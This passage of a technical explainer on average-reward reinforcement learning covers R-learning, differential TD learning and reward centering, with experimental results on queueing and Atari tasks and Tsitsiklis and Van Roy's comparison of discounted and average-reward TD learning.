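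Approximating the values makes this worse, because a small relative error can exceed the difference between two actions' values. In the earlier example, action *a* had a value 1.1 higher than action *b* when the machine was running. A neural network accurate to 0.1% could be wrong by 3 at a value of 3,000, enough to reverse their order. In Schneckenreither's example with rewards of 2, the better and worse actions have values of 100.502 and 100.482 at γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.02.

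### Learning the average separately

Anton Schwartz's R-learning (1993) removes both the offset and the discount factor. It keeps an estimate $\bar R$ of the gain and an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the relative value of each action in each state. The program updates the action it has just taken by

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\big[R_t - \bar R + \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - Q(S_t,A_t)\big].$$

If that action was the one with the highest estimate, the program also updates the gain:

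$$\bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \beta\big[R_t + \max_a Q(S_{t+1},a) - \max_a Q(S_t,a) - \bar R\big].$$

It skips this update after exploratory actions, which would otherwise distort the estimate of the gain.

Differential TD learning, which Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton introduced in 2021, uses a single error for both estimates. To evaluate a fixed policy, the program computes

$$\delta_t = R_t - \bar R + V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

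and then makes the updates

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t, \qquad \bar R \leftarrow \bar R + \eta\,\alpha\,\delta_t,$$

where η sets the relative speed of the two. If the data come from a different policy, the program multiplies both changes by the ratio of the probabilities with which the two policies choose the action.

In that case, a plain running average of the rewards would estimate the gain of the policy that generated the data rather than the policy we want to evaluate. Reweighting the rewards by the same ratio isn't enough, because the two policies also visit the states in different proportions. If we use the TD error instead, the expected change is zero in every state only if $\bar R + V = r + PV$, which is the bias equation of the policy we want to evaluate. So $\bar R$ must equal that policy's gain, no matter how often the data include each state.

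Reward centering applies the same idea to discounted values. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, keep the two updates but put the discount factor back into the error:

$$\delta_t = R_t - \bar R + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t).$$

With γ below 1, the Bellman equation no longer determines $\bar R$. An error of $k$ in $\bar R$ shifts every state's value by $k/(1-\gamma)$, so the differences between values don't change. Ordinary discounted learning keeps $\bar R$ at zero.

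The updates determine which solution the program reaches. Each update changes $\bar R$ by η times the change in a state's value, so if $\bar R$ and the values all start at zero, $\bar R$ always equals η times the sum of the values. For the machine with η = 1 and γ = 0.999, the only solution with this property has values of 6.49 and −3.49 and an $\bar R$ of 2.996. The difference between the states is the same as before, but the offset of 3,000 has almost disappeared.

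### Experiments with reward centering

Naik and colleagues first tested the method on seven states in a row, where a policy moves left or right at random. Moving off the right end gives a reward of 7, moving off the left end gives a reward of 1, and both lead back to the middle. The gain is 0.25. Centering with learned averages reduced the error in the values much faster than ordinary TD learning, especially at γ = 0.99. When the data came from a policy that favored moving right, the running average of rewards settled near 0.5, while the estimate based on TD errors stayed much closer to 0.25.

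They then combined centering with Q-learning on a queueing task. Jobs arrive one at a time, each with one of four priority levels, and the agent accepts or rejects each job depending on how many servers are free. The reward for accepting a job is 1, 2, 4 or 8. The table gives the typical size of the learned values near the end of training.

| Q-learning | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
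|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 26.6 | 268 | 1,434 |
| Centered | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The value of 268 at γ = 0.99 suggests a gain of about 2.7, so the values at γ = 0.999 should be near 2,700. The uncentered program had apparently learned only about half of the offset when training ended. Its reward per step also got worse at high discount factors. The centered program did at least as well as it did at every discount factor, and kept improving as γ rose to 1.

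Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, but it adds $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that constant to every value. When Naik and colleagues shifted the rewards in the queueing task by −8, −4, 4 or 8, ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently each time, while the centered version learned at about the same rate. In a game of catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning did well even at high discount factors, but not after they subtracted 2 from every reward. So centering helps most when the average reward is far from zero.

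*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering based on TD errors with larger neural networks. In simulated robot control, the average improvement in reward per step ranged from about 9% to 158% across comparisons. On Atari games, the average improvement was about 11%. Centering removed much of the offset, but not all of it.

Subtracting the average reward isn't suitable for tasks that end. If an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal quickly, or at all.

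### Discounted and average-reward learning compared

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, had already argued that the two approaches are almost the same when γ is close to 1, although these experiments might suggest that learning works better without discounting. They study a fixed policy whose chain is aperiodic and has all its states in one recurrent class. TD learning adjusts the weights in a weighted sum of chosen state features, which approximates the values. The discounted version includes an extra feature that is the same constant in every state, in place of the average-reward version's separate estimate of the gain.

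Let $\tilde V_\gamma$ be the approximation on which discounted TD learning settles. They prove that the differences in $\tilde V_\gamma$ between states converge, as γ approaches 1, to the differences that average-reward TD learning finds. They also prove that

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu\cdot\tilde V_\gamma = g$$

for every γ, however poor the features are. The reason is that TD learning settles where $\tilde V_\gamma = \Pi(r + \gamma P\tilde V_\gamma)$. Here Π replaces a function by its closest approximation, with each state weighted by μ. Since the features include a constant, this step doesn't change the average under μ. Taking that average of both sides gives $\mu\cdot\tilde V_\gamma = g + \gamma\,\mu\cdot\tilde V_\gamma$, as it did for the exact values.

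The two methods therefore reach nearly the same result, but they may take very different amounts of time. With an ordinary constant feature, discounted learning adjusts the offset far too slowly, hence the machine's 6,900 rounds. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that the two methods also learn in nearly the same way if the constant feature is large enough. They put the right size at about $1/(1-\gamma)$, but their calculation leaves out one factor. The feature's size affects the offset twice, when the program updates the feature's weight and when it multiplies the feature by that weight, so the right size is about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, or 32 at γ = 0.999. With α = 0.1, the error in the offset then shrinks by about 10% per round instead of 0.01%. A feature of size 1,000 would make the updates unstable at that step size.

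Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact size. Average-reward methods may have done better in earlier experiments because of a badly scaled constant feature, not because of any basic flaw in discounting. The argument covers only fixed policies, and they ran no experiments, but the results for reward centering support it. Discounted Q-learning worked well at high discount factors once the program learned the offset separately.

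The choice between the two methods therefore matters little for evaluating a fixed policy, if the program handles the offset well. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy lean toward the average-reward version when nothing in the problem calls for a discount factor, partly because it has no constant feature that could be badly scaled. When the program also chooses the policy, a discount factor below 1 can change which policy it selects. In a weakly communicating process, the span bound limits the resulting loss of gain to $(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$ if the program solves the discounted problem exactly.
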